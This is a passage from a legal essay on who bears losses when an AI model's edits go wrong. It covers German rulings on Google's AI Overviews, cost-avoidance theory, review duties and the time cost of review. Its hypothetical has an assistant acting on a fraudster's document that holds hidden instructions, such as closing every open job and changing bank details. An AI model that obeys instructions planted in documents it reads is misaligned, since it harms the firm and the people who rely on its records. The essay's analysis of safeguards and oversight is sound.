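A German court has directly considered whether a company can defend its AI by pointing out that users can check its output. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google in a case brought by a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to unrelated companies. The first source the overview cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher.

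Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers whose readers look only at the front page. The overview was self-contained and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to examine every link.

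The judges also relied on Google's control over the AI, since Google had introduced it and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges suggested that a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained and Google still had not compared the overview with its sources.

The tenant's position resembles that of the publishers, who had not run the search. Google was relying on checks that other people could have made. Likewise, a developer that blames the clerk is answering the tenant's claim by pointing to someone else's failure to check.

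But the ruling is only an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and it concerns false published statements that damaged two companies' reputations. The court awarded no damages, and it could grant the injunction without finding Google at fault. Also, a person running a search reads casually, whereas the firm pays the clerk to review. The ruling would help the tenant most if the firm had published the false inspection entry on its website. It is only an analogy for a changed account number in an internal file.

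Google told The Decoder that it plans to appeal and that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify".

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of AI summaries in LG Berlin II (2026), where a perfume seller objected to summaries that named cheap imitations of its brands. The court held that a reasonably attentive user sees such a summary as a new format for search results, not as the search company's own content. It also found that the company did not steer the content, which depended on what other websites had published. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Grünecker, describes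 the question as open and the Berlin approach as closer to the traditional treatment of online intermediaries.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin court was deciding whether the company had used the trade marks in its own advertising. But a developer could cite the Berlin ruling to argue that the fraudster's document determined the edit. The tenant would reply that the developer had decided to let an outside document change a safety record. Both courts asked who controlled the output, and the clerk had very little control over the edit.

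### Who can prevent each loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, a party lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. The comparison must include only precautions that work, so the cheapest cost avoider depends on the edit. A glance from the clerk seems to take almost no effort, but it counts as a precaution only if it would catch the harmful edit.

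| Edit | Effective precaution | Who can take it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| New bank details | Call the contractor on a known number | Deploying firm |
| Mass deletion | Delay the deletion and keep a recoverable copy | Developer or hosting provider |
| Closed safety inspection | Require the engineer's certificate | Deploying firm, if the developer offers the setting |
| Routine wording | Read the text before using it | End user |

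The firm has the contractor's old telephone number and can make calling it part of its payment procedure. The developer doesn't know whom to call, but it can build a feature that holds the edit until somebody records that they made the call.

The company that runs the system can protect every customer from mass deletions with one change, as Railway did by delaying deletions after the PocketOS incident. Asking each user to judge each deletion command would take more effort overall and work less well.

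A boiler inspection marked as closed is dangerous because the clerk can't tell from an office whether anyone examined the boiler. The engineer can tell, so the firm should require the engineer's certificate before the register shows an inspection as closed. If the product has no setting that allows this, the developer becomes the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because one feature would serve thousands of firms.

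For routine wording, however, it makes sense to place the duty to review on the user. If the assistant drafts a letter telling a tenant that the plumber will come on Tuesday, the person who arranged a Thursday visit can spot the mistake in seconds. If they miss it, the loss is usually small, and a second letter corrects it.

In principle, the parties could agree that whoever can avoid each loss at the lowest cost will bear it. But a small firm accepts the developer's terms as they stand, the clerk has little say in how the firm uses the assistant, and the tenant is not a party to either arrangement. Courts therefore have more reason to apply Calabresi's principle to the tenant's claim than to a contract that two large companies have negotiated.

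### What a fair review duty requires

In a 2013 decision about Google's automatic search suggestions, which the Munich court discussed, Germany's Federal Court of Justice said that people who fail to prevent a harm are responsible only to the extent that they could have prevented it and the law could reasonably require them to. Applied to the clerk, this reasoning suggests five conditions for a fair review duty. No court has adopted them as a single test, although the AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems include several similar requirements.

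The clerk should have to review only the few edits that matter. The developer has to make it possible to separate a new account number from 137 minor corrections, and the firm has to decide which kinds of edit need a person's approval.

The screen should also show the exact passage that prompted each edit, including text hidden in the ordinary view of the document. Only the developer can build this. It would reduce the clerk's disadvantage, because the clerk could then see an instruction to close every open job.

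The firm is responsible for giving clerks enough time to review edits and a real power to refuse them. With that power, a clerk can hold a suspicious edit without a manager's permission and without being penalised if it turns out to be genuine. An edit should not take effect merely because nobody objected before a deadline.

The last condition is an easy way to undo a mistake. The developer can keep earlier versions of each record, but restoring an old account number won't bring back money already sent. For payments and safety records, the firm needs a delay between the approval and the irreversible step, so somebody can still correct the error.

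Yao would place some of this burden on the developer through a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Among other things, the standard would require an agent to check its actions against the user's limits and be open about what it knows and doesn't know.

If the firm withholds the time or authority needed for review, the clerk's approval should not count as the clerk's fault, and the firm should bear that share of the loss. If the developer's screen hides where the edits came from, the developer should not be able to cite the approval as proof that its product was safe. Where the firm's contract requires review, a British court could ask whether it was reasonable for the developer to rely on a clause that its own product made impossible to follow. In places with weaker controls on business contracts, the clause might still defeat the firm's claim.

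If all five conditions are met and the clerk approves a highlighted change to bank details without looking at it, the clerk has been careless. The firm would still have to compensate any outsider harmed by that carelessness, but it could fairly discipline the clerk.

### Whether these controls make the assistant useless

Developers and firms may object that an assistant that keeps stopping for approval saves no time. This is a good objection to checking everything. If an edit takes three minutes by hand, the firm's 28,000 edits a year would take 1,400 hours. Comparing each of the assistant's edits with its source would take 933 hours, two-thirds of the time saved.

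Selective controls take far less time. If each of the 200 batches contains three important edits that take two minutes each, the clerk spends 20 hours a year reviewing them. Two ten-minute phone calls per batch add about 67 hours. The firm still saves more than 1,300 of the 1,400 hours. These figures are assumptions, and a firm that changes bank details all day would save less.

The delay would be a bigger problem for some uses. A firm could not let the assistant change a contractor's account number and pay the contractor the same night, and an urgent repair might be held up because nobody answers a call. The firm could reduce the delay by exempting small payments, but it would then have to accept the loss when one went to the wrong account.

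Google raised a similar objection before the Munich court, saying that liability would make AI in search engines impossible. The judges replied that Google had not substantiated this. They also counted the argument about usefulness against Google, because a feature that people must check line by line is worth much less than its maker claims. A developer that advertises hours of saved work faces the same difficulty if it later argues that the clerk should have spent those hours checking.
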